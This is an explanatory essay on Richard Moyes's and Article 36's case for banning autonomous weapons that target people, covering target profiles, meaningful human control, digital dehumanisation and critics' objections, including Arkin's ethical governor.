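# Richard Moyes's case for banning autonomous weapons that target people, and the idea of digital dehumanisation

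## What is the ban that Richard Moyes proposes, and what would it cover?

Richard Moyes is a director of Article 36, a British not-for-profit organisation that works on weapons policy and law. He argues that states should prohibit autonomous weapons systems that target people. In this debate, an autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to determine where, when and against what it applies force, without a human assessing that data first. Landmines and the automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles both fit this definition. Moyes would allow many such weapons under strict rules, but he would ban outright those that use sensors to pick out people, even where a commander keeps control of the weapon.

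Moyes came to the subject from bomb disposal. According to the staff page of Article 36, he set up and managed explosive-clearance projects for the Mines Advisory Group, a British charity, then became policy director of the campaign group Landmine Action and co-chair of the Cluster Munition Coalition. Until 2024 he also coordinated Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. He promoted "meaningful human control" as an organising term for the diplomatic discussions, and he sits on an AI ethics panel that advises the UK Ministry of Defence. His colleagues Maya Brehm and Elizabeth Minor developed parts of the case for a ban, and the coalition publishes its own statements.

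### The legal background

In Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), Brehm summarises whom international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, allows an attacker to target. An attacker may target combatants, who are members of a state's armed forces, and members of a non-state armed group who have a continuous combat role. Everyone else is a civilian, whom an attacker may target directly only while that person is taking a direct part in the fighting. The law also protects fighters who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they are in enemy hands, are defenceless through wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness, or have clearly shown an intention to surrender. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is protected.

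Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so one government can hold up a new protocol. Some delegations object to any rule that existing law does not already contain. In *International law and safeguarding human control*, a speech to a conference in Vienna, Moyes (2021) replied that the convention's preamble calls for the "progressive development" of the law, which requires more than restating existing rules.

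### Sensor, analysis, force

Moyes set out the technical model behind his proposal in *Target profiles*, a discussion paper he wrote for Article 36 in August 2019. By then diplomats had spent five years disagreeing about how to define autonomous weapons. France maintained that fully autonomous lethal weapons did not yet exist. Germany wanted to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that work without pre-defined goals, while Switzerland held that a crude and unintelligent weapon could still be highly autonomous. Moyes identified a sequence of steps that all of these definitions had in common. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and if the data meet certain conditions, the weapon applies force at a particular time and place. The sequence runs within some limits of area and duration, and no person takes part in it.

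Most weapons work differently. With a traditional gun, an artillery shell or an ordinary aircraft bomb, a person judges that the target is at a certain spot and directs force there. Moyes calls this applying force to a "where and when". No description of the target has to be built into the shell, because the person who fired it has already identified the target, even if a computer helped with the aiming. A naval mine or a missile-defence gun applies force to a "what". Its commander chooses a type of target and an area, and the weapon strikes wherever and whenever its sensors detect something that matches. Moyes puts some guided missiles in a separate category. Their operator selects one specific object or radar signal, and the missile homes in on it. The operator has chosen that particular target but not the exact point of impact.

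An autonomous weapon applies force when its sensors detect a set of conditions called the target profile. Many landmines use weight, certain torpedoes use sound, some anti-armour munitions use the heat and shape of a vehicle, and missile-defence systems use radar signatures. None of this requires artificial intelligence. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, Article 36 (2024) advised states against defining the issue by AI and against thinking of autonomous weapons as a class of objects. An armed drone, for example, is part of an autonomous weapons system when a separate computer and sensor direct its fire, but not when a human operator directs it against a specific target.

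Landmines show how a profile works and how it can cover more than the user intends. In a common type of anti-personnel mine, a weight of more than about 10 kg compresses a spring and the mine explodes. An anti-vehicle mine works the same way but needs about 150 kg and holds more explosive. People who lay anti-personnel mines want to hit enemy soldiers, but the profile covers anything that presses down with more than about 10 kg, including soldiers, farmers, most children, cattle and lorries. Raising the threshold to about 150 kg narrows the profile and brings it closer to the vehicles that the user of an anti-vehicle mine wants to hit.

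A child can still set off a mine with a 150 kg threshold. Moyes cites research that sports scientists at Loughborough University carried out for Landmine Action, which found that a skipping child can easily exert a downward force above that threshold. The child weighs far less than 150 kg, but the mine responds to force, and landing from a jump multiplies it.

Moyes concludes that a target profile is "always only an approximation of intent". A pressure sensor can register only pressure, so the designer has to translate "enemy soldier" or "tank" into an amount of pressure, which other things will also exert. Some profiles are much more specific, such as one based on the sound of a particular warship, which will match little else. But a narrow profile may miss the intended target when its signature varies, and a crude one will match things that nobody meant to hit. An unintended result becomes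 more likely the longer a weapon operates and the more varied the things it encounters.

For this reason Moyes holds that commanders must know everything a profile will match, including what they do not want to hit. Suppose a munition can make one strike, triggered by the heat of any vehicle engine, and a commander launches it at a road with two armoured vehicles and eight civilian cars. If each vehicle is equally likely to trigger the strike, the chance of hitting a military target is one in five. A commander who believes the munition "targets armour" cannot make that calculation, and so cannot judge whether the attack is lawful.

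### Two prohibitions and a set of duties

This commander lacks meaningful human control. People have it when they understand a weapon well enough, and limit where and how long it operates tightly enough, to make real legal and moral judgements about each attack. Moyes ties the limits on area and time to the structure of the law, which requires a judgement about every attack. If a weapon could roam a province for a week, one decision at the start would have to cover many separate strikes in circumstances nobody had foreseen.

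In a policy note for Article 36 in November 2019, Moyes sketched a treaty that would cover every weapon in which sensor data triggers force without human evaluation. Its contents have stayed much the same since:

- a ban on systems that people cannot meaningfully control, such as those whose target profiles change after activation, or whose profiles come from machine learning in a form that leaves commanders ignorant of what will trigger them
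- a ban on systems that target people
- duties for all other autonomous weapons systems, under which users must understand what triggers the weapon, assess the place where they will use it, and limit its area and duration

The campaign would ban autonomous weapons that target people even when a human is in control of them. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021), issued when the coalition had 180 member organisations, calls for a prohibition on these systems "regardless of whether they operate under meaningful human control". For example, a sentry gun might cover a fenced strip of ground for one hour, under an officer who knows the ground, knows that the gun fires at any human heat shape, and can switch it off. The officer may well satisfy every duty in the list above, but the ban would still apply because the gun fires at a person whom no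 human has assessed. The coalition was still calling for a ban on anti-personnel systems in August 2026, in Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

Moyes defended the same position in June 2023 before the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said that sentry guns on the Korean border can target people autonomously, although their users do not operate them in that mode, and that he would prohibit the mode. When Lord Hamilton asked whether he would still hold that view if North Korea developed an identical system, Moyes said he would. He also told the peers that the duties to understand a weapon and limit its use could count as an interpretation of existing law. He conceded that the ban on targeting people could not, or not so easily, because it was a precaution with a social basis, on "a slightly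 different footing". Moyes bases the ban on that precaution and on a moral objection to reducing people to data. A government can therefore consistently accept everything he says about control and still reject the ban.

### Which weapons fall inside the ban

The coalition's advisory note defines the banned systems as those whose target profiles "are intended to represent people". The definition depends on what a profile is meant to represent, not on everything that can match it. An anti-personnel mine therefore counts as targeting people even though a cow can set it off, while an anti-vehicle mine does not, even though a skipping child might set it off.

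The ban would most clearly cover a profile that matches the heat shape of any human body. Minor, in a podcast with Moyes and their colleague Uldduz Sohrabi, also included biometric profiles that match one individual or a particular group (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), in *Machines not targeting people*). A profile of one individual is a less obvious candidate, since someone has chosen the victim in advance. But a weapon sent out to search for a match to a stored face differs from a missile guided by an operator who is watching the person. During the search, nobody checks whether the match is correct or whether the person has since surrendered.

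The ban would not cover missile-defence systems such as Iron Dome, and Article 36 has tried to reassure governments of this. These systems use target profiles that represent missiles, rockets and mortar rounds rather than people. Their operators also understand what triggers them and control where and for how long they run, so the systems pass the test of control. They would still be subject to the treaty's duties.

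A weapon designed for use against objects is a harder case when a commander uses it against people. For example, the profile of the munition that homes in on engine heat might also match a group of people around a fire, and a commander who had noticed this might launch it at a camp with no vehicles. The designers still meant the profile to represent vehicles, so a ban that considered only design would not cover the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and supports a similar ban, would cover it by prohibiting systems "designed or used to apply force against persons" (ICRC 2022). Minor's definition in the podcast also covers both design and use. The words "or used" also address Brehm's criticism of a 2019 German army paper, which is that it confines the problem to systems primarily intended for use against people and so leaves out weapons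 with several purposes.

Weapons that target by sound are also hard to classify. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who gave evidence beside Moyes, described a sniper detector that locates a shot by its sound and can immediately fire back. (He said that nobody has deployed it, because ricochets cause errors.) The gunshot is better read as a proxy for the person who fired, just as weight is in a mine, and the advisory note treats such proxies as ways of representing a human. Treaty drafters would still need to say so, because a manufacturer could claim that the profile represents a gunshot, which is an event, and that the ban therefore doesn't cover the detector.

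The ban would not cover software that recommends people as targets if a person then decides on the attack. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) treat such software as a separate problem that needs its own rules, and call on states to halt its use until those rules exist.

### Vehicles with people inside

The proposed ban on targeting people would not cover a weapon that targets tanks, even though it will kill their crews. Such a weapon would still be banned if nobody could meaningfully control it. Minor explains that Article 36 wants to focus on a moral line against machines that sense people and reduce them to objects, and to leave weapons that target objects with people inside to the treaty's other rules. Moyes drew the same distinction in 2019, when he wrote that arguing against profiles that identify people is different from arguing against harm to people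 as an outcome.

The legal case for drawing the line between people and objects is fairly strong. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that a tank, a warship or a military radar is by nature a military objective and tends to remain one, while a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. A commander who activates a weapon can therefore predict far better whether a tank will still be a lawful target in an hour than whether a soldier will. States have already made similar distinctions, adopting stricter rules for anti-personnel mines than for anti-vehicle mines and banning lasers designed to blind people but not lasers for use against equipment. Negotiators worried about sensitive fuses and anti-handling devices, which can make an anti-vehicle mine respond to a person much as an anti-personnel mine does, but states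 still managed to write the distinction between the two kinds of mine into law.

Some military objects are harder than tanks to tell apart from civilian ones. An army may requisition civilian lorries to carry troops, and a weapon set to strike them could also strike similar lorries full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, which excludes the lorries. The treaty outline in Article 36's 2024 submission has no such restriction and relies on the user's duties instead. However, Moyes's 2019 paper suggested banning the use of weapons that would treat both civilian and military objects as targets where the two are intermingled.

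The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is harder to defend morally. The ICRC (2021) cites a study it published with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found the ethical concerns greater where weapons target humans but added that they could also arise over inhabited aircraft, vehicles and buildings. Moyes told the Lords that he found it dehumanising to process people for death without a human engaging with the decision to use force on "a specific person". But when an autonomous weapon attacks a tank, nobody engages with the decision to kill its specific driver either. If the wrong is that a machine classifies a human being as a target, the driver has not suffered it, because the machine classified a tank. If the wrong is that nobody considered the person about to die, the driver has suffered it as much as a soldier on foot would. Brehm comes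 close to granting this when she writes that many of the objections apply equally to weapons aimed at objects, though such weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances. The distinction works as a legal rule, but the moral argument does not by itself explain why the rule should treat the soldier and the tank differently.

### The weaker alternatives

Moyes's 2019 paper also says that states that refuse a full ban could permit profiles that capture people, on condition that armies effectively exclude civilians from the area. The CCW's rules for certain landmines are a model for this, since they require a marked perimeter, military monitoring and fencing. Moyes says the option has "significant weaknesses". Fences decay, and the soldiers who watch them may have to flee. Even a perfect fence would not protect a wounded or surrendering soldier inside it, and the weapon still treats the people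 it kills as sources of sensor data. The arrangement also shifts part of the burden of avoiding harm onto civilians.

The other fallback would forbid profiles that sort people by age, race, gender or other social identity, including profiles that do so unintentionally because of biased data. Moyes notes that humanitarian law does not explicitly rule out using such markers to identify combatants in wars between states. He also recalls the suggestion, in the debate over US drone strikes, that men of military age who died could be presumed to be combatants. He argues that if officials can classify people this way after their deaths, a weapon could use the same marker to choose targets. He thinks states that reject the full ban would find it hard to argue against this rule. The rule would be redundant under a full ban, and on its own it would not cover weapons that strike people regardless of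 identity, such as anti-personnel mines.

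## Is it wrong to kill a person because they match a pattern of data?

Moyes's moral objection concerns how a weapon selects a person. He applies it even when the person is a lawful target and the weapon works as its designers intended. In Article 36's *Target profiles*, his 2019 paper, he wrote that a weapon that targets people reduces them to data points and then kills or injures them simply as "producers or possessors of certain sensor-identifiable characteristics". He developed the point in the July 2021 podcast with Minor and colleagues. That October Moyes (2021), in *Statement on ethical considerations on autonomous weapons*, put it to the diplomats at the CCW. Together these texts contain an argument of roughly this form:

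1. A weapon that targets people responds to a pattern in its sensor data, such as a heat shape. It has no concept of a human being.
2. No person assesses the data before the weapon applies force, so nobody recognises the victim as a human being at that moment.
3. Killing or injuring people without such recognition treats them as objects, and this wrongs soldiers as well as civilians.
4. States should therefore prohibit weapons that work this way.

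The claims about sensors and the missing human assessment follow from the definition of these weapons. The moral claim, that killing without recognition wrongs the victim, needs a separate defence, which Moyes gives only briefly. He wrote in 2019 that a full argument was not the purpose of his paper. He argues for a ban as a precaution, because states that go on permitting such weapons risk endorsing a further dehumanisation of war and of other violence.

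Moyes told the CCW that existing practice already reflects the ethical concern. As evidence, he cited the unused autonomous mode of sentry guns and governments' denials that they use certain new drones autonomously against people. But armies may have other motives for this restraint. In the podcast, the host Uldduz Sohrabi described the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun whose maker added a human firing decision at its customers' request. According to the maker, the customers worried that the gun might make a mistake. Moyes's objection goes beyond this fear of hitting the wrong person, because it applies even when the gun identifies its target correctly.

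Maya Brehm's 2019 paper for Article 36 gives the moral claim more support. She argues that some objections are to the process of killing, whatever its results, so better technology cannot easily resolve them. In her view, a killing needs a reason, and the person who decides on it must understand what it means to kill. That person may also choose to spare someone who fits the description of a valid target. An attacker who commits in advance to striking whatever matches a profile gives up this choice. Brehm adds that someone must be able to explain afterwards why a particular person died, and that it is unfair to blame a person who could not properly understand or control the weapon. She also calls the process inhumane because it takes no account of the victims as fellow human beings of equal worth.

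Some of this does not apply to an officer who runs a sentry gun over a fenced strip for an hour. That officer has a reason for killing anyone who enters, understands the gun and can answer for the result. But the officer no longer chooses whether to kill the particular person who walks in, unless someone is watching and can switch off the gun in time. Moyes said in the podcast that whether an attacker may lawfully strike someone depends on the situation and is often uncertain. He thinks moral judgement enters the law when people have to deal with that uncertainty. If a weapon strikes whoever fits a fixed profile, nobody has occasion to make that judgement.

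### Digital dehumanisation

Stop Killer Robots has built a wider idea on the same objection. *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), an explainer Catherine Connolly wrote for the campaign, defines digital dehumanisation as reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions, or take actions, that negatively affect their lives. Her examples range from mild to severe. An algorithm may give students unfair grades, a bank's software may refuse someone a mortgage on the basis of personal data, a welfare system may wrongly flag a claimant for fraud, and facial recognition can lead the police to arrest the wrong person. Autonomous weapons are at the severe end because the harm is injury or death. Connolly concedes that digitising information about people and automating decisions with it is "not always problematic", but thinks it raises the risk of dehumanising them.

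Her account of the weapons comes largely from Article 36, and she cites Moyes's 2019 paper for the idea of the target profile. The coalition added a definition and a single scale covering both weapons and decisions in civilian life. Minor, of Article 36, had already used the phrase "digital dehumanisation" in the 2021 podcast and said that a ban could influence debates about policing, employment and credit scores.

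The term soon became central to the campaign. According to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots*, it was a main theme when 68 campaigners from 29 countries met in Costa Rica in early 2023. That October, Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* gave it as a reason for the ban and described the targeting of people by autonomous weapons as "violent digital dehumanisation".

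The scale helps the campaign find allies but gives the moral argument only limited support. In most of Connolly's civilian examples, the problem is a wrong outcome, such as a student getting a lower grade than they deserved or the police arresting an innocent person. Better data or an appeal could fix many of these cases. But the objection to the weapons is supposed to hold even when the system makes no mistake. The civilian equivalent would be software that correctly refuses a loan to someone who could not repay it, and few people would say the bank has dehumanised that applicant.

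The weapon differs from the bank's software mainly in how severe and final the harm is, since a refused applicant can still appeal. This is a good reason to demand human judgement before a killing, and it fits Moyes's remark to the CCW that limits on automated decisions that harm people are already accepted in other areas of society. But the reason depends on the severity and finality of the harm, and the use of data adds little to it.

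### Shells, mines and torpedoes

An artillery shell does not recognise anyone's humanity either, and the gunner may never see the people it kills. Moyes answers by distinguishing weapons aimed at a "where and when", which the gunner has chosen, from weapons that strike a "what". Mines strike a "what", so his objection applies to them too. Moyes accepts this, and in the podcast he called anti-personnel mines a moral and humanitarian disaster from which states should learn.

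Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks the contrast with older methods is much weaker than critics suppose. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) points to "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place without knowing whom they will hit. He also cites the Mark 46 torpedo and the CAPTOR, a mine that releases one. In each case there is already a gap between what the user intends and what the weapon strikes.

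The political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic dispute the comparison in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). They reply that a soldier who fires without knowing who is there still understands what it means to kill a human being and can take responsibility for it. They add that the torpedoes are not comparable to weapons that use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of parameters.

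Moyes cannot rely on the point about AI, because his definition includes simple mines. (His ban would not cover the torpedoes in any case, since they target vessels.) The point about understanding is more useful to him, but the officer who switches on a sentry gun also understands killing and can take responsibility. The soldier decides to use force now, based on a belief about who may be there now, while the officer decides in advance about whoever might come. This difference in timing matters, but it is one of degree, since a shell takes time to land and a sentry gun might run for only a minute.

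The argument is therefore strongest against weapons that wait or search for a long time, and weakest against weapons used briefly while someone watches closely. Moyes would ban both, but to justify banning the brief use he needs a practical reason as well as a moral one. He gave a practical reason in the podcast, saying that a simple, clear prohibition would put pressure even on states that refused to join the treaty.

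### Soldiers who hate or panic

In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) mainly objects that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately, reasons well and is immune to negative emotions. He argues that decades of psychological research show that bias, fear and fatigue badly distort human decisions in combat. He also considers it ethically problematic to reject the weapons even if they would cause fewer civilian casualties and less unnecessary suffering among combatants.

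Schwarz and Renic answer that no critic they know of assumes that soldiers are mostly good. Their concern is that a machine cannot understand human situations, vulnerability or the value of a life. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, took the same view. *Non-conscious on conscious violence* (Haiden, 2025) quotes a passage in which he grants that some humans also lack an understanding of the importance of life, but says that machines "by their very nature can never have it".

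This answers the charge that the critics idealise soldiers, but it does not explain why a soldier's capacity for understanding should matter to the victim if the soldier fails to use it. Michael Haiden, a doctoral researcher in ethics, imagines a sophisticated weapon that does everything it can to avoid killing, even at great risk to itself. Such a weapon might take more account of human life than an exhausted soldier would, and many people would rather face the weapon.

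Moyes's best reply is to look at the army as well as the individual. A soldier who shoots a prisoner out of hatred breaks a rule, and the army can punish the soldier. But when a sentry gun kills someone whom nobody has considered, it has worked as planned, because the army has decided that nobody needs to consider the people the gun kills. This explains why Moyes talks about what a society endorses. This reply doesn't settle how many lives a society should be willing to lose to avoid endorsing such killing, which depends partly on how accurate the weapons become.

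### The trouble with dignity

Many critics say that killing a person because they match a pattern of data violates human dignity, and Moyes told the CCW that this kind of processing is "blind to human dignity". In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, examined whether the concept of dignity can support a ban. She favours a ban but advises campaigners not to rest their case on dignity alone.

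The main critic she discusses is the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who objects that people use "dignity" as a name for morality in general or to express a strong feeling. Birnbacher would limit it to a few basic rights of individuals, such as the right not to be severely humiliated or used merely as a means. On this view, autonomous weapons can violate civilians' dignity because the threat of an unpredictable attack causes intense dread. But missiles and remotely controlled drones can also cause this dread. He is less concerned about soldiers, who know what war involves and may be able to opt out.

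That contradicts Moyes, who says these weapons wrong soldiers too. But many conscripts cannot opt out, and knowing that war is dangerous does not mean accepting every way of being killed. Brehm notes that the law already protects soldiers from certain kinds of injury by prohibiting exploding bullets and blinding lasers.

Two other critics doubt that a weapon's autonomy is what offends dignity. In the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Pop examines the claim that a machine programmed to kill treats a rational being as a mere object. Pop argues that if dignity rests on people's ability to make their own choices, any force that interferes with this ability offends dignity, including force from a human soldier. Pop recommends leaving the concept of dignity out of the debate. Saxton, whom Sharkey also discusses, points out that war generally compromises dignity because commanders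 sacrifice people for military objectives.

Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend human dignity but are not unique in this. She also shows that appeals to dignity can settle little. The president of KAIST, a South Korean university, promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, but did not make clear what else the promise ruled out. Dignity can even be used to argue for the weapons. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* raises the possibility that a precise weapon that kills at once would be better for dignity than a crude one that leaves people to a long and degrading death.

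Rosert and Sauer's *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) gives campaigners the opposite advice, to put human dignity first. This is attractive, Haiden explains, because an objection based on dignity would still apply even if the weapons became very good at choosing targets. Sharkey is most convinced by the argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, but that argument would weaken as the machines improved. Her advice to combine several arguments is sensible, but it does not provide one that would still apply to an accurate weapon.

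Moyes can make his case without the word "dignity" by saying that states should not let armies kill people through a process in which nobody considers the person about to die. This claim is specific enough to test against particular weapons. Haiden argues that the most prominent dignity arguments do not prove that killing by a non-conscious machine necessarily violates dignity, and that people first need to settle how to express respect for conscious life. Moyes's claim can be read as a proposal for how to express that respect.

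Haiden mentions the treatment of corpses, which is a useful comparison. A society can forbid desecrating the dead because of what the act expresses, even though the dead feel nothing. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could have a similar basis, which would match the socially based precaution Moyes described to the House of Lords. This argument is less open to the objections than the claim that every such killing wrongs its victim. But it gives weaker support for a ban, because a government with a different view of what respect requires could reject the ban.

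The weaker version does help with the case of the tank crew, whom nobody considers either. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says that aiming at a vehicle "greatly alters (and simplifies)" the moral and legal considerations, even if the weapon is meant to destroy crewed vehicles. If the ban expresses respect, states can reasonably apply it to weapons that seek out people, where its meaning is clearest, and cover weapons that target tanks under other rules.

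### When a person approves the target

The proposed ban does not cover software that recommends targets for an officer to approve, although Minor called such systems "hugely problematic" in the 2021 podcast. They are a difficult case for anyone who thinks killing by pattern is wrong because it reduces people to data. The software has already reduced the person to data before the officer sees the recommendation, and the officer may know nothing else about them.

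Approval can also be very quick. Schwarz and Renic cite an account that operators of Project Maven, a US military targeting programme, could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Speaking in Vienna in April 2024, Renic warned that people who work within such systems hand over more and more of their judgement to algorithms, according to Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life* (2024). In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous violence dehumanises the people who carry it out as well as its targets. Approving a long list of targets could dehumanise an officer in the same way.

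Stop Killer Robots has widened its work for similar reasons. Its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* cited reports that Israel had used software to suggest human targets in Gaza, and that officers had quickly approved large numbers of them with minimal checks. The coalition concluded that strikes on nominally approved targets "do not sit far from" strikes by autonomous weapons. It also warned that an army could make such software part of an autonomous weapon by connecting it to an armed platform.

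In Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, announces that the coalition has expanded its mandate beyond autonomous weapons to include AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and the automation of harm by armed actors. She describes a "pipeline of harm" that starts when someone collects personal data without informed consent and can end with an algorithm that targets individuals. A treaty on autonomous weapons is still the coalition's main objective.

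In March 2026, Guyot and Moyes set out Article 36's position that rules should be in place before any further use of such software. The rules should prevent the software from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, make the use of AI traceable, and require states to be open about what the systems do and what harm results. They should also give individuals a right to keep their personal data out of military targeting systems and require private companies to protect that right.

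Moyes would thus halt the software only until there are rules, but ban the weapons altogether. If reducing people to data were enough to make a killing wrong, he would have to ban both. His position makes more sense if the main wrong is that no person seriously considers the attack. An officer who investigates a recommendation, looks for other evidence and is free to reject it can give the attack that consideration. An officer who accepts a recommendation every 45 seconds probably cannot, and then there is little moral difference between that officer's strikes and those of an autonomous weapon.

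The right to withhold data would be hard to apply in war. Armies gather much of their intelligence without consent and are unlikely to let enemy fighters opt out. Duties on the companies that hold personal data look more workable, because regulators can enforce them before a war begins.

Some states say that AI-based targeting can improve the protection of civilians. Guyot and Moyes reply that the pattern so far has been more attacks with "scant human evaluation", and that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have suffered in real conflicts. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it does not show that the states are wrong about what the software could do. Guyot and Moyes give no casualty figures. To test the states' claim, researchers would need to compare the civilian harm an army caused using the software, including in attacks it would not otherwise have made,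 with an estimate of the harm the same army would have caused without it.

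## Would a more accurate machine answer the objection?

A ban could lead to more deaths if machines became better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), the roboticist Ronald Arkin concludes that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". He points out that soldiers have kept committing atrocities through some 150 years of humanitarian law. His explanations include revenge for dead comrades, unclear orders, poor training and pressure to produce a high body count.

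Arkin argues that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it cannot clearly identify a target. It can also carry sensors better than a soldier's eyes, combine information from many sources and work without fear or anger. It could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin mentions that some believe this tendency led the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He thinks there might even be a moral imperative to use robots if they came to follow the law of war better than soldiers do.

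Heller's 2025 criticism of the idealised human soldier supports this argument, and governments have made milder versions of it. In a 2019 statement that Article 36 quotes, the United Kingdom told the CCW that emerging technology could improve military decisions and allow smaller, more precise strikes in cities.

### The ethical governor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, describes prototype software, built in Arkin's laboratory, that is meant to keep an armed robot within the law. When the robot's planning software proposes a lethal response, the governor checks whether it is ethically permissible. If it is, the robot may carry it out. If not, the governor replaces it with a "null response", so the robot does not fire. The governor then prompts the planning software to look for another course of action and warns the operator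 of a possible breach.

Arkin explained the rules behind this check in a 2017 paper for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The prohibitions come from humanitarian law and an army's rules of engagement. The robot also needs a positive obligation, derived from a human commander, before it may attack.

The governor relies on the robot's sensors, so a rule against shooting people who have surrendered will not block the shot if the sensors register a surrendering soldier as an armed attacker. Arkin lists recognising people who are hors de combat among the "profound technological challenges". He expects success "not soon and not easily", and thinks it most likely in narrow, well-defined situations. As of 2013, he had tested the prototype only in simulation, and he supported a moratorium on deployment. Four years later, he thought such technology was probably a decade or two from use in battle.

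Maya Brehm, in her 2019 paper for Article 36, calls the governor an imaginary "techno-fix" that relies on an unspecified future technology to remove today's problems. This criticism will lose force if the technology arrives. She also objects that the idea treats moral conduct and legal interpretation as computations, and a working governor would not answer that objection.

A more practical reply to Arkin is that most of the advantages he lists do not require a robot to fire without human approval. A remotely operated robot doesn't need to protect itself either, and it can carry the same sensors. An army could even fit a human-controlled weapon with a governor, software that could block an unlawful shot but never start one. The proposed ban would allow this because it covers force that sensors trigger, not software that only prevents it. Soldiers' mistakes can therefore lead to a different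 conclusion from Arkin's. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) draws on his service in a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue for human judgement.

The ban's disadvantages would be greatest where no person could approve the shot in time, or where an enemy had jammed the radio link. Arkin expects both conditions to lead armies to adopt autonomous weapons. An army that could not use an accurate autonomous weapon there might use artillery instead and kill more civilians. The humanitarian argument for these weapons therefore still holds, but in fewer cases than Arkin suggests.

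### Selecting some people or striking everyone

Stop Killer Robots argued in its July 2021 advisory note that a weapon targeting people must either pick out certain people or strike everyone in a location, and that both approaches raise legal problems.

A weapon that picks out certain people may be unable to sense what makes them lawful targets, because the law makes people targetable "only on a contextual, case-by-case basis". Moyes told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that even carrying a gun does not automatically make someone a lawful target. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft could look the same on camera whatever the motive, but the law still protects the thief from attack if the aim is to sell the weapons for personal gain. If the aim is to help the enemy, an attacker may lawfully strike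 the thief for as long as that participation lasts.

A soldier watching the theft might not know the motive either. If in doubt, the soldier must presume the thief is a protected civilian, and a programmer could give a machine the same default. The example therefore doesn't prove that a machine must do worse than a soldier, but it does show that better cameras cannot settle every case and that someone has to judge how much evidence is enough.

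More discriminating weapons also create a problem of control. A commander can easily understand a profile that matches any human heat shape, but would find it harder to predict what would trigger one based on clothing, movement and behaviour, even if it might make fewer mistakes. Moyes accepts that commanders need not know every sensor value, provided that testing has established what the weapon will strike. But Noel Sharkey told the same committee that there was no formal way to test an autonomous weapon, and that laboratory or simulation results would not show how it would behave in battle. Making a weapon more accurate could therefore bring it closer to falling under Moyes's other prohibition, on systems that people cannot meaningfully control.

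The alternative is a weapon that strikes everyone in an area. This avoids the problem of telling people apart, but it is indiscriminate if civilians are present, so the army has to keep them out. The coalition shares Moyes's doubts about such exclusion zones, including the burden they put on civilians. In the podcast by Minor and colleagues, Moyes said an army could drop leaflets or put up warning signs, then behave as if it no longer had to care whether anyone had stayed behind. Brehm adds that people found inside such a zone may have to prove they are not targets, although the burden of proof should be on the attacker.

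How much these objections matter depends on the place. Clearing a town puts a heavy burden on its residents, some of whom will be too ill or frightened to leave. But a sentry gun in a border strip that has been closed to civilians for decades would displace nobody. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who opposes these weapons, grants in *Robots and respect* that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged. In the border strip, the two-sided reply has to rely on what happens to soldiers.

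### A wounded soldier in an empty valley

Suppose an army has removed every civilian from a valley and set a sentry gun to fire at any human-shaped heat source there for one hour. An enemy soldier walks in with a rifle. The gun fires, a bullet breaks the soldier's arm, and the rifle falls.

The soldier was a lawful target before the shot. The law forbids another shot if the wound has left the soldier defenceless or the soldier clearly signals surrender, but not if the soldier pulls out a pistol with the other hand. The heat sensor registers a human shape in every case, so the gun fires again even when the law forbids it, and keeping civilians out of the valley does not prevent that.

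An engineer could add a camera and a rule against shooting anyone who has dropped a weapon. But the ICRC warns that a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it and fire. There is also no single agreed way to surrender. France and Belgium, among others, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. A wounded soldier may also lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy to get medical help.

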